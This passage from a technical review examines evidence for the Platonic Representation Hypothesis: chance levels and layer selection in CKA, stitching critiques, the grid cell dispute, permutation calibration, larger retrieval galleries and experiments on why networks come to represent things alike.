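$$D=\frac{\big(\sum_r\lambda_r\big)^2}{\sum_r\lambda_r^2},$$

where the λ are the variances along the layer's principal directions. For normally distributed activations, D takes the place of d in the formula. A layer with 4,096 neurons but an effective dimension of 50 would have a chance score of only 0.05 on 1,024 inputs. How much of a published score comes from chance therefore varies from layer to layer. Researchers can measure it by shuffling the pairing of inputs, which applies to similarity scores the same reasoning as control tasks for probes.

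### Picking the best pair of layers

Huh and colleagues kept only the best match among all pairs of layers, which inflates the result even if each score is unbiased. If each pair of unrelated layers has a 5% chance of passing a threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 independent pairs passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

For M pairs, the expected maximum is at most

$$\mathbb E[T_{\max}]\le\mu+C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

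where μ is the average chance score, σ measures how much chance scores vary, and C is a constant. With normally distributed, independent scores, the best of 144 pairs (two networks of 12 layers) lies about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 768 pairs (32 layers against 24) about 3.2. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller, but it still grows with depth. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* demonstrates the effect with artificial models whose layers contain only random numbers. The highest CKA between two such models was systematically larger with 128 layers each than with two. Correcting each pair of layers separately did not remove the inflation, because the selection happens afterwards. One has to shuffle the inputs and then repeat the whole search.

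Layer selection is less of a problem for the neighbour scores that Huh and colleagues emphasised. The chance level for these scores is about 0.01, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.001 if the inputs behave independently. Even if a few inputs that appear on many neighbour lists made the spread several times larger, the best of 768 layer pairs would by chance score far below the highest reported agreement of 0.16. Chance and layer selection therefore cast much more doubt on claims based on CKA than on the claim that pictures and captions share some neighbours. Re-analyses that correct for both effects can show how far each claim holds.

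### Changing the CKA score without changing behaviour

A corrected score can still be a poor guide to whether two networks work alike. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when one copies a layer's activations and moves some of the points in the copy. If a single point x̂ out of n moves ever farther away, they proved that linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

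$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathrm{average}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}.$$

With 10,000 images, a typical point and an effective dimension of 100, the CKA limit is 0.001. All the other images keep the same positions relative to each other, and the change would not affect the next layer if its weights were perpendicular to the direction of the move. The researchers also moved the activations of a whole class of images in a trained classifier, choosing a direction that kept the classes separable by the same boundaries. CKA fell to nearly zero, although one linear classifier could still classify both versions with more than 90% accuracy.

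They then retrained a small image classifier to produce whatever CKA scores they chose between its own layers, while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.4% when they made the first and last layers as similar as possible, to 85.5% when they did this for all layers, and to 85.4% when they made all layers as dissimilar as possible. They could even make the table of scores look like a Christmas tree or a goblin with almost no loss of accuracy. In one retrained network, the main change was that part of a single class had moved far from the other images.

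This also affects the evidence on very wide networks, whose long runs of nearly identical layers differed from one network to another. Davari and colleagues removed this pattern from networks up to five times the normal width, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. They cite later work that traced the original pattern to a few dominant images, so such outliers also occur in ordinary training, not only when researchers create them.

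CKA can also be high for networks that have learned different things. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained classifier with one that had memorised random labels and an untrained one. The early layers of all three had high CKA with each other, although their filters looked completely different. Shuffling the inputs would probably not reveal this problem, because even a random layer preserves some of the similarities between the photographs it receives.

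Davari and colleagues write that they do not intend to cast doubt on CKA as such, and that some of their manipulations may not arise in many applications. They recommend using several measures together, but researchers still have to decide what to do when the measures conflict. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) report in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that common measures disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random seeds learn similar representations.

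### Stitching networks that have little in common

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations, but it can succeed even when the two networks rely on different information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise ten colours from plain coloured patches and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They then joined the early layers of the colour network to the later layers of the digit network, and trained the connector on coloured patches so that each colour would produce a particular digit. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. By the usual criterion, the two networks were compatible, although the coloured patches contained no shapes.

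Simple algebra helps to explain the result. Suppose a layer sorts its inputs into ten tight clusters with centres c₁ to c₁₀, and the receiving network expects its ten classes at t₁ to t₁₀. If no centre is a weighted sum of the others, there is always a matrix S with

$$S\,c_i=t_i\qquad\text{for }i=1,\dots,10.$$

A linear connector can therefore send each cluster wherever the receiver needs it, so the sender only has to separate the classes. When Smith and colleagues replaced the sender with clusters of random noise, the stitch to the digit network still worked. Accuracy fell when they spread the noise more widely, which made the clusters harder to tell apart.

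They repeated the test with larger networks. Each column gives the accuracy of a stitched network when the connector is placed before that part of the receiver.

| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 3 | Block 5 | Final classifier | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes of photographs into a birdsong classifier | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered noise into an ImageNet classifier | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
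| Classifier trained on images with misleading textures into an ImageNet classifier | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

Smith and colleagues strongly reject the idea that a shared understanding of reality made these stitches possible, since photographs, birdsong and random noise share no such reality. But Huh and colleagues relied mainly on comparing neighbours and used stitching only as supporting evidence. Smith and colleagues also departed from the usual procedure by training the connector on a different task from the receiver's. Their tests show that successful stitching doesn't prove that two networks use the same information, but they don't show that every earlier success was meaningless. The table suggests that stitches near the output are the least informative, because networks there have already sorted inputs into classes. Stitching at the early layers is harder in the larger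 networks, though Smith and colleagues suspect that training the connector for longer might have helped.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) accepts the criticism and attributes the problem to invariances, the changes in an input that a network ignores. Standard stitching doesn't check whether the two networks ignore the same changes. The paper also argues that judging a stitch only by its final outputs is too forgiving. It instead trains the connector so that the stitched network's activations match the receiver's own from the join to the second-to-last layer.

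### The dispute over grid cells

Design choices can also create the similarity researchers are looking for. The best-documented example compares networks with brains. Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian entorhinal cortex, and each one fires when the animal is at any of several places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Biologists think these cells help with path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its movements. Several groups trained artificial networks to path-integrate and reported units with similar firing patterns. This looked like strong evidence for convergence, since a network and a brain with the same task had apparently found the same unusual code.

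In these experiments, a simulated animal wanders around a square arena. A recurrent network receives the animal's velocity at each step and has to report its position. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, used networks that report position as the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that each fire around one location. They got the same results with three different architectures.

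| Shape of each place cell's target activity | Activities or connections must not be negative | Pattern in the trained units |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bump | No | Square grids |
| Bump with a ring of inhibition around it | No | Irregular patterns |
| Bump with a ring of inhibition around it | Yes | Hexagonal grids |

The mathematics shows why the ring matters. One can describe a bump with a surround as a narrow bell curve minus a wider one, with heights α_E and α_I and widths σ_E and σ_I. A Fourier transform splits this shape into waves, and in one dimension the strength of a wave of frequency k is

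$$\tilde f(k)=\alpha_E\sigma_E\,e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2}-\alpha_I\sigma_I\,e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}.$$

Without the surround, only the first term remains, and it is largest at k = 0, which corresponds to a constant with no repeating pattern. The wide surround mainly weakens low-frequency waves, so with suitable heights and widths the strongest wave has an intermediate frequency. Networks trained on such targets tend to learn waves of about that frequency, and three such waves at 60° to each other form a hexagonal lattice. One of the three architectures learned the grids without doing any path integration.

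Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to track an animal's location and tested how often grid-like units appeared. They varied the architectures, optimisers, targets and seeds, concentrating on settings that had produced grids before. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit passed a threshold. Most networks learned to locate the animal to within 10 centimetres, but few had any grid-like units. Networks trained to output plain coordinates or simple bell-shaped bumps didn't develop them. The published successes depended on a target with a surround, the Difference-of-Softmaxes, which some of the papers described as an ordinary difference of two bell curves.

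Even with that target, a modest change in its width could make the grids disappear. The width also set the spacing of the grid, and almost every network learned only one spacing, whereas animals have several. In a search of 1,086 runs with a closely related target, one run outscored the standard setting, but two runs with the same settings as that run and different random seeds scored poorly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells a range of sizes and several firing locations each, as real ones have, the networks reported position as accurately as before but learned no grids. They concluded that earlier researchers had built the known answer into the training targets.

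Sorscher and colleagues replied, and Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered them in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. According to that paper, Sorscher and colleagues treated the critique as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the unified theory already explained the new results. They also reported that grids were robust to the width of the target, and included code in which simple bell-shaped targets produced lattices. The 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues does state that surrounds and non-negative activity are essential, and defends its constraints as biologically plausible.

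Schaeffer and colleagues found that the new code produced square lattices, which vanished when they changed the learning rate, the optimiser or the share of units randomly switched off in training, although path integration still worked. They also said that the reply had tested only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, and that grids were still fragile between 8 and 20 centimetres. They objected to the papers presenting grids as a natural result of path integration, not to tuning itself.

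Dorrell and Whittington (2026), who have their own theory of grid cells, review the dispute in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* They don't consider fine-tuning fatal, because the brain could use the right settings. They see the choice of target as a more serious problem, since bumps with surrounds fit real place cells less well than plain bumps, and many targets that are more realistic don't produce grids. But they consider the link between grid cells and path integration strong. For example, removing a type of receptor from the region disrupted grid cells but spared other cells that respond to location, and the animals became worse at path integration. They think path integration can explain grids, but only when combined with a need for precise position codes and with biological limits on activity.

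The dispute also led to a warning about comparing networks with brains. Earlier work had predicted the activity of mouse neurons from path-integrating networks almost as well as from the neurons of other mice. Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks with a higher effective dimension gave better predictions, and that two other groups had reported the same for vision in macaques and hearing in humans. More varied activity gives a regression more independent signals to combine, so a good fit may partly reflect dimension as well as a shared code.

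### Whether differences reveal more than similarities

Efros's objection to the Wikipedia pictures and captions would hold even if every score were unbiased. He also argues that the differences between models reveal more than their similarities. On this view, researchers should look for inputs that one kind of model can represent and another can't. Isola, who is looking for universals, gives such cases less weight.

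Anyone who picks inputs on which networks agree will overestimate their overall agreement, and anyone who picks paintings or birdsong may underestimate it. Christopher Wolfram, who studies similarity between language models at the University of Chicago, told Quanta Magazine that a test on one dataset doesn't show whether the result holds on others, particularly strange ones.

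## Whether the agreement survives stricter measurement

Part of the score in the 2024 comparison of pictures with captions might have come from chance and from the search over layers, and its 1,024 Wikipedia pairs might have been an easy test. In 2026, several groups reran the comparison with stricter methods, mostly on the same models. Their conclusions differed much more than their numbers did.

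### Correcting a score by shuffling

Real activations are correlated, so it is safer to measure the chance level on the networks themselves than to calculate it for random numbers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić do this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* with a method called permutation calibration, which works for any similarity score:

1. Compute the score for the correct pairing of pictures and captions, s_obs.
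2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, with K between 200 and 500.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores and find the threshold τ, the score at position 0.95 × (K + 1), rounded up.
4. Rescale the correct pairing's score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

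A shuffle leaves both clouds of points unchanged, including the number of neurons and the correlations between them. It removes only the matching between captions and pictures, so any score that remains comes from chance. With 19 shuffles, for example, the correct pairing passes only if it scores higher than every shuffled one. Unrelated networks would pass at most 1 time in 20.

When researchers report the best match among all layers, they also have to calibrate the search. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of the language model, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the highest, so that each shuffled result benefits from the same search as the real one.

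Calibration can reverse which pair of networks scores as more similar. Suppose two small networks have a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, and two large ones have a CKA of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65. The calibrated score is 0.20 for the small pair and 0.14 for the large pair.

When the researchers compared unrelated random tables, the method gave false alarms no more than 5% of the time. Its results also closely matched those of an existing formula for removing the bias from CKA. Its main assumption is that the inputs are interchangeable. If a test set contained twenty photographs of the same car, the shuffling would have to keep them together.

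### The rerun on 204 pairs of networks

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original experiment with 12 language models and 17 image networks, which make 204 pairs. They calculated how strongly each score, before and after calibration, correlated with the language models' ability.

| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
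| Procrustes score (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes row covers only 48 pairs because the calculation is slow. All 204 pairs stayed above chance on both CKA and the neighbour score after calibration, so there is still evidence that pictures and captions have something in common globally. Calibration mostly removed the evidence that global agreement grows as language models improve.

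Another test compared the distances between nearby inputs, using a version of CKA that gives weight only to close pairs, and showed no agreement after calibration. The networks therefore increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. The researchers called this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. They found the same pattern for video, although the neighbour score rose with language ability only for the two largest video networks.

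### When the correction itself changes the trend

Shi and colleagues question whether the lost CKA trend says much about the networks. They start from an exact formula for the average CKA over all shuffles:

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{D_A\,D_B}}{n-1},$$

where D is a layer's effective dimension (the participation ratio). Every pair of layers therefore has its own chance level, while the neighbour score has the same chance level, k/(n − 1), for all of them. When researchers calibrate the maximum over layers, the threshold follows the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that agrees best.

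Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.62 and a chance level of 0.60, and another has a CKA of 0.55 and a chance level of 0.10. The maximum is 0.62 and its threshold is about 0.60, so the calibrated score is 0.05. The second pair would score 0.50 if calibrated separately. The score of 0.05 correctly reflects that the maximum is barely above chance, but it hides the strong agreement between the layers in the second pair.

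Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between model size and CKA in four families of language models.

| Family | Trend in raw CKA | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia kept its trend because its raw scores grew faster than the thresholds. At fixed depths (the middle and last layers), the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. The researchers conclude that convergence in global geometry remains an open question.

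Their alternative has problems as well. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, so no trend in those families could be statistically significant. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which the researchers hadn't expected. They report that calibration changed the trend in bias-corrected CKA by at most 0.06 in any family, whereas Gröger and colleagues found that the correlation for that measure vanished. The first result describes trends within families and the second a correlation across all 204 pairs, but they are still hard to reconcile.

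The most worrying result is that the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ reverse when extreme activations are not trimmed, as they were in the original experiment. The CKA trend falls from 0.70 to −1.00, and the neighbour-score trend from 0.84 to −0.92. The neighbour score is robust to the choice of calibration, but its trend can depend on whether extreme activations are trimmed first.

### Agreement on relations and agreement on distances

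Unlike the neighbour score, CKA covers all inputs and uses exact distances. You et al. separate these two differences with a score that covers all inputs but ignores distances.

Their score uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. For n points, the tree has n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. In the earlier example of five photographs on a line, network A's tree links cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to truck, and truck to ship. Network B's tree links dog to cat, cat to horse, horse to ship, and ship to truck. The trees share two of their four links, so the score is 0.5.

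On the same 204 pairs, this score generally rose with model size, even after calibration. Its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968. You et al. concluded that agreement on which inputs are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

They then made both scores stricter by giving each shared link a weight,

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

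where d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two networks, after putting both on a common scale. Here τ is the tolerance for a mismatch, not the calibration threshold. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1, and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour score kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value, and the tree score kept 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%.

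Scores have to fall as the tolerance τ shrinks, because the formula penalises the same mismatch more heavily. Better evidence that the agreement weakens under stricter measurement is that the rise in both scores with model size also flattened. The two scores diverged once the tolerance was very small. At τ = 0.001, all pairs were still above chance on the neighbour score, while 85.3% were on the tree score. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% were above chance on the neighbour score and 40.2% on the tree score.

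The claim about global structure has weaker support than it seems to, because the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. Shi and colleagues point out that every minimum spanning tree links each point to its nearest neighbour. If a tree lacked one of these links, adding it and removing a longer link from the same point would make the tree shorter. Nearest-neighbour links make up at least half of any tree, and they made up about 88% of the shared links in 136 pairs of image networks and language models. The remaining links, which join separate clumps of points, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues found no clear trend with model size.

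They also tested whether the networks put all distances in the same order but stretch them unevenly. If so, some rising curve should convert one network's distances into the other's. The best such curve explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line, so the networks' distances disagree in order as well as scale.

### Enlarging the gallery

These tests mostly looked for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, so "local" meant the nearest 1%. If a test set has only four pictures of cars, a network that recognises cars will list the other three as neighbours of each one, whatever else it represents about cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev, Ginosar and Efros) made the test harder by keeping the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and increasing the number of candidates, first to one million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned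 web images.

They compared the image network DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA. At k = 10, the score fell from 0.135 with the original gallery to 0.008 with 15 million pairs. At that score, a query's two lists of ten shared 0.08 items on average, so at least 92% of queries had no shared items. At k = 1, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

A larger gallery also lowers the chance level, but this accounts for at most 0.01 of the drop. A more important control compared networks of the same modality, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP. Their scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 with the same enlarged galleries. Two networks can therefore still match on fine differences among millions of inputs, but an image network and a language model mostly don't.

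Cross-modal agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the gallery, at k = n/100. To see how both results can hold, suppose that every input belongs to a category that makes up 1% of the gallery, and that two networks agree perfectly on the categories but arrange the members of each category in unrelated ways.

| Gallery | Inputs per category | Score at k = 10 | Score at k = n/100 |
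|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | about 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | about 1 |

In the small gallery, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the rest of its category. In the large one, they are the ten most similar of 10,000, and these differ between the networks. For a picture of a car, the nearest neighbours might reasonably include a car in the same pose for the image network and a caption naming the same model of car for the language model.

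Real networks share more than this example allows. Shi and colleagues measured how quickly the score at k = 10 falls as the gallery grows from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Each doubling of the gallery multiplied the score by about 0.67 for an image network and a language model, by 0.86 for two image networks, and by 0.99 for two copies of a language model with different seeds. For unrelated networks the factor is 0.5, as it is in the invented example once the categories are large. The factor for the image network and language model is above the 0.5 expected with no shared fine order, but closer to that than to complete agreement.

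Koepke and colleagues argue that the local agreement reported by Gröger and colleagues and the coarse agreement in their own results are the same thing. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to the change of scale, because ten neighbours cover a smaller region in a larger gallery. This doesn't really contradict Koepke and colleagues, who enlarged the gallery to look at a finer scale. The original trend also depends on scale, since with a million candidates, better language models still agreed more with DINOv2 at k = 10,000 but not at k = 10.

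### Coarse categories and fine order in ImageNet

ImageNet's labelled categories allow a more direct test of coarse and fine agreement. Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini model write detailed descriptions of ImageNet's validation photographs. They then compared DINOv2's representations of the photographs with 12 language models' representations of the descriptions. They used the agreement between pairs of image networks as a realistic upper limit.

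Cross-modal agreement reached 83 to 92% of this ceiling on CKA but only 51 to 58% on RSA, which compares the rankings of all pairwise distances. CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which activations vary most, whereas RSA gives every distance equal weight. RSA peaked at 0.75 when calculated from only each network's three strongest directions of variation, which carried 80% of the weight in CKA, and fell to 0.55 as the rest were added.

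Adding the weaker directions made each network's distances match its own full representation better, so those directions weren't noise. Each network therefore has a consistent fine arrangement of inputs, but the two arrangements differ. This is the main reason to think that image networks and language models share broad categories but not the fine order of inputs.

Other figures from the same experiment complicate that conclusion. When Koepke and colleagues calculated RSA separately within each category, cross-modal agreement reached 77 to 85% of the ceiling. When they compared only the average positions of the categories, it reached 84% (0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of image networks). Relative to the ceiling, the networks matched about as well within categories as between them. The within-category percentages may be high partly because the ceiling is low, since image networks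 may also agree less with each other within a category. Still, it would be too strong to say that the networks share no fine order.

Koepke and colleagues also used the descriptions to test whether the gap comes from information that captions leave out. Agreement rose with description length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. They conclude that the two kinds of network organise the same information differently. Alternatively, the later sentences of a generated description may add few visual details, in which case some information would still be missing at 500 words.

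### How networks could share neighbours but not distances

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents an input as a weighted sum of directions, one for each of the input's attributes. A photograph of a crow might combine directions for "bird", "black" and "outdoors". An input has the same attributes whichever network processes it, but the directions and their weights depend on the network.

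Suppose each input has m attributes, the directions are nearly perpendicular, and every squared weight lies between φ²/m and Φ²/m. If two inputs share s attributes, their similarity, leaving aside small errors, satisfies

$$\phi^2\,\frac{s}{m}\;\le\;\text{similarity}\;\le\;\Phi^2\,\frac{s}{m}.$$

If m = 10, φ² = 0.8 and Φ² = 1.2, an input that shares eight attributes with the crow has a similarity between 0.64 and 0.96, and one that shares four has a similarity between 0.32 and 0.48. Every network places the first input closer to the crow, but one network might give it a similarity of 0.65 and another 0.95. An input that shares seven attributes has a similarity between 0.56 and 0.84, so it could rank above or below the one that shares eight.

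The same reasoning could explain the effect of larger galleries. Among 1,000 inputs, only a few may share eight attributes with the crow, so its nearest neighbours are the same in different networks. Among millions, thousands may share eight or nine, and their ranking depends on each network's weights.

To test the idea, the researchers extracted attributes from 24 models with sparse autoencoders and recalculated the neighbour scores from the attributes alone. Agreement was usually higher than with the original activations, especially between models of different modalities. Subtracting each network's average activation from its activation for every input also raised agreement for all pairs. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to the largest current models, which have far more.

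Bangachev and colleagues also dispute that chance explains why wider networks have higher CKA. They argue that a wider layer has more room for nearly perpendicular directions, which reduces interference between attributes and makes representations truly more alike. In their data, the directions became closer to perpendicular as width increased, but the activations did not. Their objection is reasonable against explanations that treat activations as random numbers, but weaker against shuffling, which measures the chance level on the real activations.

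### Newer language models and better captions

Newer language models can test whether agreement still rises with ability. The strongest model in the original study was Llama-3-70B. Koepke and colleagues evaluated 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs, fitted a straight line to the original models, and checked whether it predicted the agreement of the models that beat Llama-3-70B on at least one benchmark. They measured the quality of the prediction with

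$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where y is a model's actual agreement with DINOv2, ŷ the line's prediction, and ȳ the average of the newer models. A perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² ranged from −1.75 to −0.58. At −1.75, the line's squared errors were 2.75 times as large as those from guessing the average. Agreement seemed to have levelled off. The line fit better on HellaSwag, which tests common sense (R² = 0.30), and Wikitext, which tests language prediction (R² = 0.49), but recent models score so well on such tests that they hardly differ. The result therefore depends on the benchmark. The image network also stayed the same throughout, which might limit how far agreement can rise. Koepke and colleagues saw the same levelling off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they didn't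 test improving image networks alongside improving language models.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the captions were the problem, because Wikipedia captions are short and often describe little of what the picture shows. They compared 21 language models with the image network DINOv3 and correlated the neighbour score with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

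| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| CC3M (short, written by a model) | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia (short and noisy) | 0.46 |
| DOCCI (long and detailed, written by people) | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened to about 10% | 0.59 |

After calibration, the DOCCI result was 0.66. The correlation with ARC, a test of science questions, was 0.73, but the correlation with GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, was not significant. The researchers suggest that agreement with image networks is more closely related to knowledge about the visible world than to reasoning.

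The shortened captions show that length alone isn't the explanation, though a summary can keep the most important details of a careful description. These collections also contain different pictures, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the pictures. The results don't directly contradict the levelling off, because a correlation across 21 models can be high even if the best models have stopped improving on the measure.

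Herbst and colleagues also found that the agreement was concentrated in the later layers, and that about 100 dimensions of the language models' activations, out of 1,536 to 5,120, captured most of it. This fits the ImageNet result that a few strong directions carry much of the shared structure, although that result involved only three directions.

On detailed captions, the best pairs of separately trained image and text networks scored above 0.3. They scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, two systems trained specifically to match pictures with captions, but lower than the newer Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B. Pairs of two image networks or two text networks scored about 0.5. CLIP can match pictures with captions despite its modest score, so a low score alone doesn't mean that the match between two representations is useless.

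### Translating without paired examples

A different kind of evidence would be a practical task that works only if two representations have similar shapes, such as translating between embedding spaces. In 2025, Jha and colleagues proposed vec2vec, which converts vectors from one text embedding model into the vectors another model would produce, without any examples of the same text embedded by both models.

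The program isn't told which vectors belong together, so it has to learn the translation from other constraints. One is cycle consistency, which requires that translating a vector into the other space and back returns the original. This isn't enough by itself, because a translator could swap all the cooking texts with all the sports texts on the way out and swap them again on the way back. The translated vectors must also be distributed like real vectors from the second model. If cooking texts form a large, tight cluster and sports texts a small, loose one, the swap would violate this requirement.

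Such a method has to find the correspondence from the shapes of the two clouds, so its success can't come from a score that rises with width or from a lucky choice of layer. It can still fail where a shape is symmetrical. The months lie roughly on a circle, and rotating the circle by one month gives nearly the same shape. The method needs other information, such as the position of words for snow, to place January correctly.

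This evidence has limited bearing on the Platonic hypothesis. Both models process text, and everyone in the dispute accepts that networks of the same modality agree fairly well. Text models also learn from overlapping data. A trained translator can distort the space, so it can translate well even if the distances between texts differ from one model to the other, much as a stitching connector can join layers that differ.

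Researchers have also tried to match pictures and words without paired examples. Koepke and colleagues note that these results come from restricted settings and don't scale to realistic data. One of the methods was tested on collections of only 100 categories, which requires only the coarse structure that the similarity scores already detect. There is more evidence that a few paired examples are enough. Herbst and colleagues cite work that joined an existing image network to an existing language model using small connecting layers and a limited number of pairs, and the combination outperformed CLIP. The shared structure is therefore good enough to build on, although training on pairs supplies part of the match.

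### What counts as convergence

These groups all accept that pictures and captions share more neighbours than expected by chance, and that two networks of the same modality agree much better than an image network and a language model. None found close agreement on exact distances across modalities.

The two groups disagree on whether this counts as convergence. Gröger and colleagues see their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, because networks that converged on the same distances would also converge on the same neighbours. Koepke and colleagues think full convergence would require agreement on fine differences. They describe image networks and language models as having overlapping *Umwelten*, using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it.

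Part of the disagreement is about whether the hypothesis means that networks' representations are becoming more alike or that they will end up the same. If it means they are becoming more alike, the current size of the gap matters less than whether it keeps shrinking as both kinds of network improve. The 55-model check couldn't show this because it kept the image networks fixed. If it means they will end up the same, a score of 0.3 is far short when two image networks reach 0.5, and the scores in large galleries are even further short.

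Further measurement could settle some of this. Shi and colleagues suggest tracking how agreement changes with model size at several ratios of k to n, which would show whether better models agree more about close neighbours or only about broad categories. Koepke and colleagues propose testing how much of a picture survives translation into text and back into an image. If a description of under a thousand words were enough to reconstruct the picture, language and images would carry nearly the same information, and the remaining differences between networks would have to come from how they organise it.

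## Whether the agreement survives changes of data, objective and architecture

The 2026 reruns compared already trained networks, which differ in data, objective, size and design at once. Finding out why they agree requires changing one of these factors while keeping the rest fixed, or looking at fields where the factors vary more than they do for photographs and English text.

### Shared examples and shared labels

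In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained networks while varying how many training examples two networks shared and, separately, how much their tasks overlapped. They used an 18-layer image classifier (ResNet-18), a variational autoencoder (which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it), and a small language model (nanoGPT). They repeated the training with ten random seeds, or six for text, to separate the effect of overlap from that of the seed.

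For the data experiments, the researchers varied the share of training examples that each pair of networks had in common. Two networks that each learned from 10,000 photographs, for instance, might share all of them, or 5,000, or none. For the task experiments, the researchers built ColorShapeDigit800K, a collection of artificial pictures that vary in colour, shape and digit. One network can learn to name the colour and another to name the digit from the same pictures. If those two end up less alike than two networks trained with the same labels, the task must be the reason.

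Both kinds of overlap were associated with higher similarity in many of the settings. The 2026 version of the paper, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, extends the experiments to large language models and to diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The effect was clear when networks classified images or text, and weaker when they generated text. If the statistics of the pictures alone fixed the representation, new labels would not change it, so these results are a problem for the data view in its pure form.

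The data experiment measures the effect of sharing training examples, but the shared-origin argument is mostly about training sets that come from the same source, which need not have any examples in common. This may also explain the weak trend in text generation, since two halves of a text collection have much the same statistics whether or not they overlap.

The researchers also found that adversarial examples made for one image network were more likely to fool another when the two networks were more similar. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer.

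### How far a score on one dataset carries over to another

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) tested how much comparisons between networks depend on the choice of test inputs. It used 64 image networks and 23 collections of images, including everyday objects, flowers, aircraft and medical scans. For each collection, it calculated CKA for every pair of networks, giving 2,016 scores. It then correlated the scores from one collection with those from another.

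A high correlation means that the pairs of networks that are most alike on one collection tend to be the most alike on the other, but their scores can still differ. If three pairs score 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80 on flowers and 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75 on medical scans, the correlation is exactly 1, although every score has changed. Across all pairs of collections, the average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Scores on one collection therefore predict fairly well which pairs of networks will be most alike on another, but they predict the scores themselves poorly.

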